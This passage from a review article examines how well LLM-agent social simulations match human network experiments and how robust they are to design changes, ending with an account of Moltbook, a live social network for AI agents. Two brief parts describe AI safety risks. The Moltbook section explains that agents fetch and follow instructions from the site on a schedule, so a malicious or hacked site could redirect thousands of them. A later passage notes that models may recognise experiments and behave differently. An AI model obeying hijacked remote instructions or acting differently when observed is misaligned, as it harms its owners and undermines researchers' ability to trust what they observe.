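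It's hard to know in advance whether the theory will work on a given real network. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared similar calculations with simulations of Watts's model. The calculations located the tipping point accurately on a Facebook network and a map of internet connections, but not on the other networks tested. Baumann and Starnini used only artificial networks with little clustering, so a reasonable next step would be to rerun their simulation on a real friendship network.

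### Where a message starts

Baumann and Starnini chose their seeds at random. Starting a post with well-connected agents should require fewer seeds, much as fewer committed agents can overturn a convention if they are hubs. But in Watts's simulations, the best-connected agents were far more likely than average ones to trigger large cascades only on sparse networks, not on dense ones, where few agents respond to a single contact. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) found that in networks divided into communities, a cascade needed fewer seeds if it started with well-connected agents. It could spread to another community only if there were enough links between the two, and the number of links required was the same whichever agents started the cascade.

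In all these studies, the researchers built the network, but Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents decide whom to listen to. A run begins with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The types differ in their model or in their role (such as "Explainer" and "Verifier"). At each of 100 steps, a new agent joins with 50% probability, so a run should end with about 54 agents. The program also proposes three links per step. For each link, the sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it, and the receiver decides whether to accept and how much communication to allow.

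When agent types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually gained more influence, measured as outgoing communication divided by incoming communication. For example, GPT-4.1 agents gained more influence than GPT-4.1 mini agents. But role could matter more than model strength. Explainers tended to become more influential than Verifiers even when the Verifiers ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Explainers on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

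In these networks, the program favours types that already communicate a lot when it proposes links, so some of their growing lead comes from the code. The receiver's prompt also names the sender's model, so agents may prefer GPT-4.1 because of its name rather than the quality of its proposals. Hiding the names and proposing links evenly across types would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the agents' own judgement.

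Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information about 50 questions for five rounds. They counted how many agents answered correctly and how many hallucinated (stated made-up information as fact). Correct answers became more common and hallucinations rarer when the more prominent agents were also the more reliable ones, and the opposite happened when the less reliable agents were prominent. They report that hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread to others.

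This is plausible, and it fits the results from Chataigner and colleagues' star-shaped teams, where replacing the central agent's answer did the most damage. But the published curves compare networks with reliable and unreliable agents at the centre, so they don't isolate the effect of position. A cleaner test would be to plant the same false statement with a central agent and then with a peripheral one in the same network.

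Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tried limiting how much the dominant type of agent could send to the other type. This modestly increased the share of correct answers when the dominant agents were less reliable, and gradually reduced it when they were more reliable. A designer who wants to contain false claims this way therefore has to know which agents are reliable to decide whose messages to restrict.

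## Human network experiments repeated with LLM agents

Baumann and Starnini had no human data to compare their cascades with, and most simulations of people aren't compared with human data either. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on LLM simulations and found that 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements of whether the output was believable, including 15 that used no other check.

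Repeating a human experiment is a stronger test of a simulation than judging whether its outcome looks believable, because the simulation can fail to match the known human result. Very different outcomes can look believable, such as a group whose members cooperate less over time and one whose members learn to trust one another. Researchers can also give the agents the same rules, payoffs and network that people had, and compare individual decisions as well as group averages.

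However, the model may have read about the original experiment, and agents that recognise it may reproduce its result from memory. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same objection to the naming game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tests for this by showing six models a simulation's instructions and asking what the experiment is and how it should turn out. The simulation fails if at least three of them identify the experiment's purpose.

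### A hidden map and three neighbours

In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published one of the best-known human network experiments in *Collaborative learning in networks*. Groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil. In each of 15 rounds, all players picked a spot at the same time and learned how many points it was worth. They could also see which spots their three neighbours had picked and how many points each had earned.

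The researchers ran 232 games on eight networks, plus 24 in which all 16 players searched alone. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014) explain in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* that exploring new spots helped the group, but a player benefited from copying a successful neighbour. Each player therefore had a reason to let the others explore.

Every player had three neighbours in every network, so the networks differed only in how the links were arranged. The average distance between two players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 links across the networks. Players saw only their own neighbours' choices, so a good spot could become known beyond the finder's neighbours only if one of them copied it. Groups on networks with short paths scored higher.

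This contradicted an earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman, who had concluded, according to *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), that networks which spread information faster do worse in the long run. To see why that could happen, suppose Ada finds a hill worth 80 points while a peak worth 100 is still undiscovered. If the paths between players are short, all 16 may be on Ada's hill within a few rounds. They earn more immediately but stop looking for the peak. If the paths are long, players far from Ada earn less for longer, but one of them may find the peak in the meantime.

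Whether fast or slow networks do better depends on how players copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated agents that looked at three contacts and copied a solution only if it improved their own score. When agents copied the contact with the highest score, slow networks did better on complex problems. When they copied the most common solution among the three, fast networks did better, because the group took longer to settle and explored more. People in the Mason–Watts experiment seem to have been closer to the second rule, as they were disproportionately likely to copy a spot that two or three neighbours had chosen.

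*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) reports the opposite result from another human experiment, a data science competition. Groups on networks that spread information slowly did better in every trial. The advantage of short paths was therefore found on one task and doesn't hold for human groups in general, so LLM agents shouldn't be expected to reproduce it on every task.

### The search repeated with LLM agents

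In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) put LLM agents on the same eight networks. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from 2025. In each round, the prompt listed every cell that the agent and its three neighbours had tried so far on a 101 × 101 grid, with the payoffs. The original maps aren't public, so they generated 60 new ones at three levels of difficulty. Each type of agent played 480 games (8 networks × 60 maps).

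The LLM agents came in two versions. In the first round, the prompt for one version included an extra instruction to choose the first cell at random.

For comparison, the researchers also built two kinds of Bayesian agent, which are ordinary code. These fit a smooth surface to the payoffs seen so far and estimate each cell's payoff and how uncertain that estimate is. One kind then picks the cell with the highest value of

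score = estimated payoff + κ × uncertainty

If one cell has an estimate of 70 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has an estimate of 60 with an uncertainty of 20, an agent with κ = 1 chooses the second (a score of 80 against 75). With κ = 0.5, it chooses the first (72.5 against 70). The other kind of Bayesian agent chooses the cell with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far.

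| Agents | Payoff in last round | Games in which someone found a cell worth at least 99 | Change in average payoff per extra link of distance | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, standard prompt | 84–91 | 25–54% | −0.4 | 77% |
| LLM, random first choice | 93–97 | 62–76% | −1.4 | 86% |
| Bayesian, both kinds | 97–100 | 91–99% | −1.0 and −1.3 | 74–75% |
| Random choice in every round | 39–47 | 11% | – | Under 1% |
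| People in 2012 | – | – | −4.7 | 54% |

The fourth column covers all 15 rounds. Short paths helped both kinds of Bayesian agent and the LLM agents with random first choices. With the standard prompt, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The human players' payoffs came from different maps, so only the direction of the effect can be compared with theirs. Even the direction is less certain than it looks, because the human trend rests on only eight networks and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08) when He and colleagues averaged all the games on each network.

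In the last round alone, path length had no detectable effect on any of the artificial agents' scores. By then nearly everyone had reached a good area, and short paths had only got them there sooner. A random cell was worth about 45 points, and the LLM agents with random first choices ended at about 95, so arriving one round later lowers an agent's average over the game by roughly (95 − 45) / 15 = 3.3 points. Across the full range of networks, these agents' average varied by about 1.4 × 1.7 = 2.4 points, less than the effect of a one-round delay.

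The extra sentence in the prompt, which told agents to start at random, mattered far more than the network. Without it, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so the whole group learned the value of one cell in the first round when it could have learned the value of 16. Adding the sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, over three times the full range of the network effect for any artificial agent. It also raised the payoff in the last round by 6.5 points, so it did more than speed up the search. The easiest way to improve such a team is therefore to spread the agents out at the start, which the environment could also do by assigning each one a different cell.

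The artificial agents also bunched together more than people did. By the last round, they were 2–3 cells apart on average, compared with 10 for people. Agents that close together have little new to report to their network neighbours, so the network hardly matters.

The copying rates may overstate how often agents follow their neighbours, because the researchers counted any choice within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice as copying. If two neighbouring agents have both found the peak and stay there, each counts as copying the other in every round. The Bayesian agents had copying rates of 74–75% even though they have no rule for copying. Counting only moves to a new area would give a clearer measure.

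The Bayesian agents showed the same advantage of short paths as people did, although nobody designed them to resemble people. Finding that advantage among LLM agents is therefore little evidence that they search as people do.

### Cooperation among students and among agents

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at individual decisions. It repeated an experiment from *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), in which 1,229 students from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, took part.

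About half of the students were on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and the rest were on an uneven network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each student chose to cooperate or defect against all neighbours at once. For each neighbour, a student earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if the student defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. A student with three cooperating neighbours would earn 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

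Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. Cooperation levels were nearly the same on both networks, although many theoretical models had predicted that uneven networks would encourage cooperation. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected showed no such tendency and may even have been slightly less likely to cooperate when their neighbours did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. Some students cooperated or defected almost regardless of what others did.

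In a second part, the program gave every student new neighbours in each round. The LLM version used the same networks and sequence of new neighbours. The agents' two options were called "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise, and the prompt described their neighbours as human.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine open-weight models on the grid. The models' levels of cooperation varied widely, and the researchers continued with the one whose level was closest to the students', a version of Llama 4. Like the students, its agents started out cooperative, soon became less so and then levelled off. They also cooperated about equally on both networks when their neighbours were fixed, as the students had. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

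| Network | Students | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' averages only roughly matched the students', and the agents varied less than the students in every case. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce √(0.29 × 0.71 / 51) = 6.4 points if every agent cooperated with probability 0.29 in each of the 51 rounds. The agents on the uneven network may have varied more because they had different numbers of neighbours and so faced different situations.

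The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. On the grid, their probability of cooperating typically differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points after they had cooperated and about 24 points after they had defected. The agents' probability of cooperating often changed more sharply than the students' as more neighbours cooperated. After a defection on the grid, it changed in the opposite direction from the students'.

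Some students may have played at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with random players. This brought the group closer to the students in several respects, but a gap of about 26 points remained after cooperation on the grid. Adding random players automatically widens the range of behaviour, so the improvement isn't evidence that the other agents had become more realistic.

The agents' limited memory may explain part of the difference. From the second round on, the prompt described only the previous round, while the students could remember the whole game. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect that the slow decline in cooperation came from conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors. Agents given only the previous round can't respond to defections from earlier rounds in this way.

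### Three rules, one average

The following example shows how a group can have the right average for the wrong reasons. Imagine three towns of 100 people, each with a different rule:

- In the first town, everyone cooperates 40% of the time, whatever the others do.
- In the second, 40 people always cooperate and 60 never do.
- In the third, each person's chance of cooperating is 20% plus half the share of townspeople who cooperated in the previous round.

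All three towns average 40%. In the third, this is because 20% + 40% / 2 = 40%. But they respond differently to change:

| Town | Average | If 20 random people start to cooperate always | If the 20 least cooperative people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| Fixed types | 40% | 52% | 50% |
| Response to others | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the first two towns, the other 80 people still cooperate at an average rate of 40% after the first change, for a total of 20 + 80 × 0.4 = 52 cooperators. In the third, the 80 respond to the 20 and their rate rises to 50%, for a total of 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60. The second change helps only where some people are reliably less cooperative than others.

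Someone who knows only the average can't predict any of these differences. Individual records would reveal the rules, since players in the second town have rates of either 0% or 100%, and choices in the third follow the previous round.

### Forecasts, causes and interventions

Matching human behaviour at the group level can be enough for forecasts under conditions close to those tested. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose their model for its fit on the grid with fixed neighbours, so the uneven network is a fairer test. On that network, cooperation among the agents followed the same general course as among humans but was 9 percentage points lower. That might be close enough to predict whether cooperation will decline in a similar group of students, but not its exact level.

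Newer models may forecast some group outcomes better. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeats Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The researchers tested 13 models, having agents pick four titles, read the lyrics and decide which songs to recommend. As in the OASIS voting test, agents generally followed others' choices more than people did. When the list was sorted by popularity, agents shifted away from independent choices about four times as much as people, on average. But more capable models tended to shift less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because people heard the songs, while agents only read the lyrics.

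Reproducing an outcome is not enough to explain its cause. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) distinguishes producing a phenomenon from having a plausible mechanism for it. The Llama 4 experiment shows that cooperation can decline without the students' variety or their way of responding to neighbours, but not why it declined among the students. In the search task, the researchers changed only one sentence, so their result establishes that bunching at the start hurts these gpt-oss-120b teams. It doesn't establish that bunching hurts human teams, who already started far apart.

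Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder still, because the rules for individual behaviour must stay accurate when conditions change. When players got new neighbours in every round, average cooperation on the uneven network fell by 8 points among the students but rose by 5 among the LLM agents. The same students played both parts one after the other, however, and may have become less cooperative with experience. Still, someone using the simulation to decide whether to shuffle groups would have expected cooperation to rise.

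Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how agents respond to changed incentives in the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. In the changed version, the player who refuses gets 40 points, so they do better by refusing any offer below 40. Only one of 12 models, the only one trained to reason, set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. Two moved theirs in the wrong direction. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may do better.

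In another of Bin Tareaf's games, four players repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common pool. Eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did by the end. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of an intervention could therefore choose a model using only data from before the change, record its predictions for every later round, and then compare them with what people did. The Spanish data would already allow this, because the researcher could choose a model using the data on fixed neighbours and test it on the data on new neighbours.

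## An echo-chamber simulation rerun with small design changes

Researchers can also test a simulation without human data by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the result changes. Four researchers at the University of Southern California did this with a small simulated social network in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). In October they published a larger version of the experiment, and some of the results differed from those in the first.

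### A hundred agents with fixed opinions

Each of the 100 agents has a short biography, a follower count and a stance on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Stances range from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) and never change. The experiment therefore measures who interacts with whom, not whether opinions become more extreme. An echo chamber here means that agents mostly reply to and repost others on their own side.

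The 100 agents have about eight neighbours on average, and a few hubs have many more. A run lasts 15 rounds, and each agent has a 30% chance of acting in each round, so a run contains about 450 decisions (100 × 0.3 × 15). An active agent sees up to five recent posts by its neighbours and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. No agent replies or reposts in the first round, which suggests that posts become visible only in the round after they are made, as under synchronous updating. The researchers ran each version 30 times, mainly with GPT-5.2.

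They used two measures. The same-group share is the fraction of replies and reposts that go to an agent in the same group (opponents, supporters or neutral). Stance assortativity corrects this share for chance:

assortativity = (same-group share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Suppose there are only two groups and 60% of replies stay within a group. If each group writes and receives half of the replies, 50% would stay within a group by chance, and assortativity is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. But if one group writes and receives 80% of the replies, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% would stay within a group by chance. Assortativity is then (0.6 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25, so agents reply to the other group more often than expected by chance, even though most replies stay within a group.

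### Like-minded neighbours and partisan hubs

The researchers first varied how many like-minded neighbours agents had by swapping links between agents, keeping each agent's total number of neighbours the same.

| Starting network | Assortativity of the links | Assortativity of the interactions | Same-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least like-minded | 0.02–0.10 | 0.142 | 46.2% |
| Middle | 0.12–0.20 | 0.247 | 54.2% |
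| Most like-minded | 0.22–0.30 | 0.287 | 53.8% |

The May paper describes this as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to something like an echo chamber, because the same-group share passes 50%. But there are three groups, and if both measures use the same ones, the figures in the table imply that chance alone would produce a share of about 35–39%. Agents in the least like-minded network therefore already favoured their own group, and the other two networks strengthened that tendency.

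Some of this effect is automatic. Agents can interact only with neighbours, so those with more like-minded neighbours will reply to like-minded agents more often even if they choose posts at random. A run in which the program picks the posts at random would show how much the language model adds.

The next change gave the hub positions to one side. The same-group share was 75.9% with supporters of regulation as hubs and 69.0% with opponents. Assortativity didn't differ significantly, so the higher share may only mean that more traffic involved one group, as in the 80% example. The version with randomly assigned hubs started with links about as like-minded as those of the middle network in the table, yet its same-group share was at least 69%, compared with 54.2% for the middle network. The May paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the effect of either change.

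### Two results that reversed within five months

In May, doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277 and the same-group share from 54.2% to 56.8%. Raising the activation probability from 0.3 to 0.5 made no significant difference, nor did extending the agents' memory window from two rounds to four.

Ye, Cao and colleagues repeated these tests with four models in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). The table shows how much each change raised or lowered assortativity. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

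| Change | GPT-5.2, May | GPT-5.2, October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability 0.3 to 0.5 | No clear change | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory window 2 to 4 rounds | No clear change | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed of 5 to 10 posts | +0.030 | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |

For GPT-5.2, activation probability matters in the October results and feed length doesn't, the reverse of the May results. The October results are more reliable because the researchers paired each run with one in the other condition that used the same random seed, which removes some of the chance variation, and corrected for the number of tests. The May estimate for feed length lies outside the October margin of error, which runs from −0.018 to +0.021.

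The rules of the feed may explain why its length hardly mattered. The feed is the prompt's only record of the past, so the memory window probably sets how many rounds back it reaches. If so, an agent with eight neighbours has at most 8 × 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 posts to choose from on average, which is already below the limit of five, so a limit of ten gives it little more to read. Raising the activation probability to 0.5 increases the supply to 8 posts, and a window of four rounds increases it to 9.6, which gives agents more chances to find a post they agree with. This explanation fits every model except GPT-5.2, which didn't respond to the longer window.

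If this explanation is right, feed length might matter a great deal on a busier network. A test that changes one setting at a time can't detect this.

### The same persona in bullets and in prose

The October experiment also varied whether the prompt presents the facts of each agent's persona as bullet points or in full sentences. With GPT-5.2, using full sentences lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the difference of 0.145 between the least and most like-minded networks in May.

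In paired runs of different versions, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The target figure is hard to interpret without a repeat run of the same version, because feeds diverge as soon as one agent acts differently. The shift in assortativity is better evidence that the design changes affected whom agents targeted, since it is an average over 30 pairs of runs and far larger than its margin of error.

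The results differed with other models. Prose lowered assortativity by 0.035 with Gemini and made no clear difference with Claude or DeepSeek. The same-group share rose by 7 points with DeepSeek and fell by 5 with GPT-5.2.

Layout may not be the only cause, because the bullet version gives the stance as a number with a key, such as −2, while the prose version puts it in words, such as "strongly oppose". Testing bullet points with the stance in words would separate the two effects.

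The 76-point swing in cooperation mentioned at the start comes from a companion experiment, in which two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The persona, written as prose, a bullet list or a table, described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. GPT-5.2 showed the swing when the persona changed from prose to bullets, while DeepSeek V3.2 barely reacted. The October rerun found almost the same effect. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with prose and 23.0% with bullets, while DeepSeek's rate fell by 1.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was as sensitive to format as GPT-5.2.

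Ye and colleagues also had each model play against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. In these games, the gap between prose and bullets averaged only 27 points for GPT-5.2. They conclude that interaction between two LLM agents can amplify small differences, which is plausible because one agent may defect in response to the other's defection. But the prompt for games against programs describes the opponent as following a fixed policy, while the prompt for games between agents describes it as a model with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 agents with a table persona cooperated 97% of the time with a copy of themselves, yet against the programs they cooperated 59 points less often than agents with a prose persona. The description of the opponent may account for part of the amplification. Using the same description in both settings would test this.

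### Narrower claims and unsupported ones

Suppose a researcher concludes from such a simulation that debates about AI regulation turn into echo chambers. If this happens only when agents start with many like-minded contacts, the researcher can limit the claim to such networks. Readers can then check whether the claim applies to a real network by measuring how many like-minded contacts people have in it.

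If the result appears only when the personas are written as bullet points, the claim about people can't be limited to the cases where it holds, because a persona's layout doesn't correspond to anything about a person. Unless the researcher has an independent reason to trust one layout, the simulation no longer supports that claim. It may still support a claim about AI agents with a particular prompt, because engineers do have to choose a layout for those prompts.

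The two papers build this distinction into a form called the Social Simulation Audit Card. Researchers first state their claim and what would count as preserving it. They then list the changes they will test, and mark each as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. After the runs, the claim gets one of four verdicts:

- Robust: it holds under all the changes tested, with enough runs to tell.
- Scope-limited: it holds only under some of the relevant conditions.
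- Implementation-sensitive: an irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: there are too few tests, or they are too imprecise.

By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive. Ye and colleagues give the verdict "inconclusive" on whether the network contains an echo chamber, because they hadn't specified how high the measures must be for a network to count as one.

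Both papers judge activation probability and feed length to be irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim, but people differ in how often they log on, and platforms choose how many posts to show. In the OASIS cascades, the amount of activity also affected how closely the results matched real data. Sensitivity to these settings seems more like a limit on the claim than a fault in the simulation, as long as their values correspond to something measurable on a real platform.

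### How much to trust these simulations

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that five obstacles to these simulations are tractable: too little variety, bias about particular groups, a tendency to give pleasing answers, human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. In one study they cite, researchers gave interview transcripts from 1,052 people to a model. The resulting agents predicted these people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

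They recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. This is a sensible use, but the interview study is only indirect evidence for simulations in which agents interact. Someone could predict every agent's survey answers well and still mispredict the group's behavior, which also depends on who hears whom and when.

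Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress the failures of such simulations in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*. In one study they cite, an assigned persona accounted for under 10% of the variation in people's judgements. In another, GPT-4's human-likeness score dropped from 51% after three turns of conversation to 13.3% after 20. They also warn that models may recognise that they are in an experiment and behave differently. Researchers try to prevent this with human participants by hiding the purpose of a study.

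Much of this evidence comes from models far weaker than current ones, and some of it measures skill rather than resemblance to people. For example, GPT-4 made less money than human traders, but a model that made more would not necessarily simulate human traders better. The warning about models that recognise experiments is likely to stay relevant for longer, since more capable models may be better at recognising them.

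The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that current simulations have serious faults, and both propose fixes. Wu and colleagues take the middle position that researchers should carefully limit their claims. Their example is a simulation in which diversity usually doesn't improve a group's performance, but which might miss conditions under which it does, such as extreme individual bias.

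A stricter view is that simulations should be used only to generate hypotheses. LLM agents aren't human, so even a perfectly stable result isn't evidence about people until someone tests it on them. The May paper replies that researchers already use simulations to evaluate public-health measures and platform rules, and that stronger claims should require stricter tests. A result that holds when the prompt and model change deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though it is still weaker than evidence from people.

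The reply justifies the tests but doesn't refute the stricter view, because a result can be stable and still wrong if all the models share a stereotype. Stability is most useful for choosing which hypotheses to test in expensive human experiments, a use the stricter view allows. According to both papers, claims about people need separate evidence.

Another objection is that all methods, including surveys and experiments on people, are sensitive to their settings. The researchers agree, but point out that other fields have standard checks for this. Social scientists, for instance, repeat an analysis under many reasonable sets of assumptions.

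The number of runs required is a more practical problem. The researchers' checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), covers 13 kinds of choice. With two versions of each, 30 runs per combination and four models, testing every combination would take 2¹³ × 30 × 4 = 983,040 runs. Changing one choice at a time would take 14 × 30 × 4 = 1,680 runs, or about 756,000 agent decisions in a simulation the size of the echo-chamber one.

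The May paper recommends testing less when the claim is modest, starting with the design choices most likely to affect it, and reporting which choices remain untested. This makes small simulations practical to check, but it helps less with the largest ones, such as OASIS with a million agents. Researchers could test a smaller version, but group size can itself change the outcome, as it did in the naming game.

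### What to vary, configure and write down

TRAILS is a list of things to vary. EASE, from Sarangi and colleagues, is a way of building a simulator so that researchers can change one part without touching the others. The name stands for environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. ODD+LLM, from Downes and colleagues, adds five sections to ODD, a widely used template for describing simulations, so that someone else can rebuild the program. All three cover the clock, the medium and the actions:

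| | TRAILS: vary | EASE: configure separately | ODD+LLM: write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Turn order, activation, length of a step | Which agents are active, whether they act together or in turn, how many actions each may take | Length of a step, who acts when, order within a step, whether model calls run at the same time |
| Medium | Network, feed ranking, what agents can see, layout of past messages | How the program selects each agent's observations | Channel and visibility, exact prompt text, how much history it includes |
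| Actions | Available actions, required format of replies | How the environment carries out an intended action | How the prompt lists the options, how the program reads replies, retries, what others see after a failure, how often failures occur |

The last cell covers choices that TRAILS largely leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, for example, the program retries an unreadable reply once and, if that fails, counts it as a defection. If one persona layout produced more unreadable replies, its agents would look less cooperative than they were. A published failure rate would show whether this happened.

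Sarangi and colleagues show why the rules for actions need their own setting. They tested whether agents running on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, do more when an algorithm picks their ten posts than when they see the latest posts from accounts they follow. With a limit of 12 actions per step, both groups averaged just over 11, so the feed seemed to make no difference. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions with the algorithmic feed and 15.6 with the other, a significant difference that the lower limit had hidden. But 16 actions in response to ten posts is unrealistic. When the researchers asked the model to act realistically and to reason before acting, agents took about two actions and the difference disappeared.

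They also rebuilt an older echo-chamber simulation in which agents, unlike those in the USC experiment, can change their beliefs. On a network with hubs, polarization (the variance of beliefs) rose by 0.590, almost exactly as in the original. On a random network it rose by 0.460, about half the original figure. They then moved the agents to a platform resembling Twitter and changed one part at a time:

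- Agents normally saw their own previous opinion in the prompt. Without it, final polarization fell from 2.99 to 2.70, and beliefs moved more than twice as much per step.
- Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B changed the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' from 0.41 to −0.11. Agents no longer resembled their neighbours.

These figures come from five runs per version, but changing the model made a large difference. Testing only Qwen would not have revealed the main sign of an echo chamber.

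The evidence for better documentation comes from the naming game, whose two-letter version Downes and colleagues rebuilt with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 20 runs settled on the letter M when they addressed the model as the player, compared with 7 of 20 when they addressed it as an observer predicting Player 1's next word. The runs also took about 5 rounds instead of 16. The original paper mentions the observer's role, but a reader could easily miss it. Five other choices, such as the layout of the agent's memory, made no detectable difference in 20 runs.

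None of the 28 simulations reviewed fully specified its main model call. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well they documented this call, papers with policy-relevant conclusions averaged 0.72 and papers that explained a mechanism averaged 1.00. If the difference is real, policy-relevant claims are harder to check, even though they need the most checking. The sample is small, however, and the difference may arise because policy simulations tend to be more complex.

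None of these remedies makes a simulation valid. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-organised configuration can still contain a prompt that gives away the desired result. No one has yet shown that ODD+LLM helps people rebuild a simulation correctly. Downes and colleagues propose to test this by giving readers completed descriptions and checking whether they can reconstruct the model calls.

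## Moltbook: AI agents on a live social network

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. An agent posts in a topic-based forum, called a submolt, and other agents comment, reply to comments and vote. The feed can rank posts by votes, as in OASIS's simulated Reddit. People can watch but aren't supposed to take part.

Moltbook runs in real time, and links form as agents follow and reply to one another. No experimenter sets the time steps or the network structure. Each agent's owner chooses its model, writes its instructions and decides when it runs, and researchers usually know none of these details.

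### How an agent takes part

Moltbook's agents generally run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives an LLM access to files and tools and wakes it at regular intervals. The owner adds a "skill", a text file of instructions from Moltbook. In the original version, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, the agent had to fetch a second file from Moltbook's website and follow it if four hours had passed since its last visit. A later copy on the site Remote OpenClaw shortens the interval to 30 minutes, which raises the maximum from 6 visits a day to 48.

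Each agent therefore acts on its own schedule, but they all fetch the same instructions. Whoever controls the website can change what thousands of agents do on their next visit. Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone hacked the site.

According to the copy of the skill file hosted by LM Studio, agents can post, comment, upvote and create communities. In one visit recorded in a public log from ChatBotKit, a service for building agents, the agent fetched its instructions, opened its dashboard, answered comments on its own posts, then looked through the "hot" feed for posts to upvote. Other visits leave no public trace. In a log of 29 April from ChatBotKit (2026), an agent could read the feed but not post, comment or vote, because its owner hadn't verified an email address and connected an X account.

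Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Meta did not disclose the price, and Moltbook's founders were due to join its AI research division on 16 March (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *meta acquires ai agent social network moltbook*). The site was still running in early October, when De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 10,000 new posts a day. But the number of agents active in a week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000, and only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

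### Human-looking curves and shallow threads

De Marzo and colleagues compared eight months of activity on Moltbook with published results on Reddit and Twitter. As among people, a few posts and forums attracted most of the activity, and discussions slowed down in a similar way. On Twitter, a conversation's relative growth rate is inversely proportional to its age, so it is a tenth as high after ten hours as after one. The decline on Moltbook was somewhat steeper. According to the fitted curve, the rate after ten hours was about a seventeenth of the rate after one.

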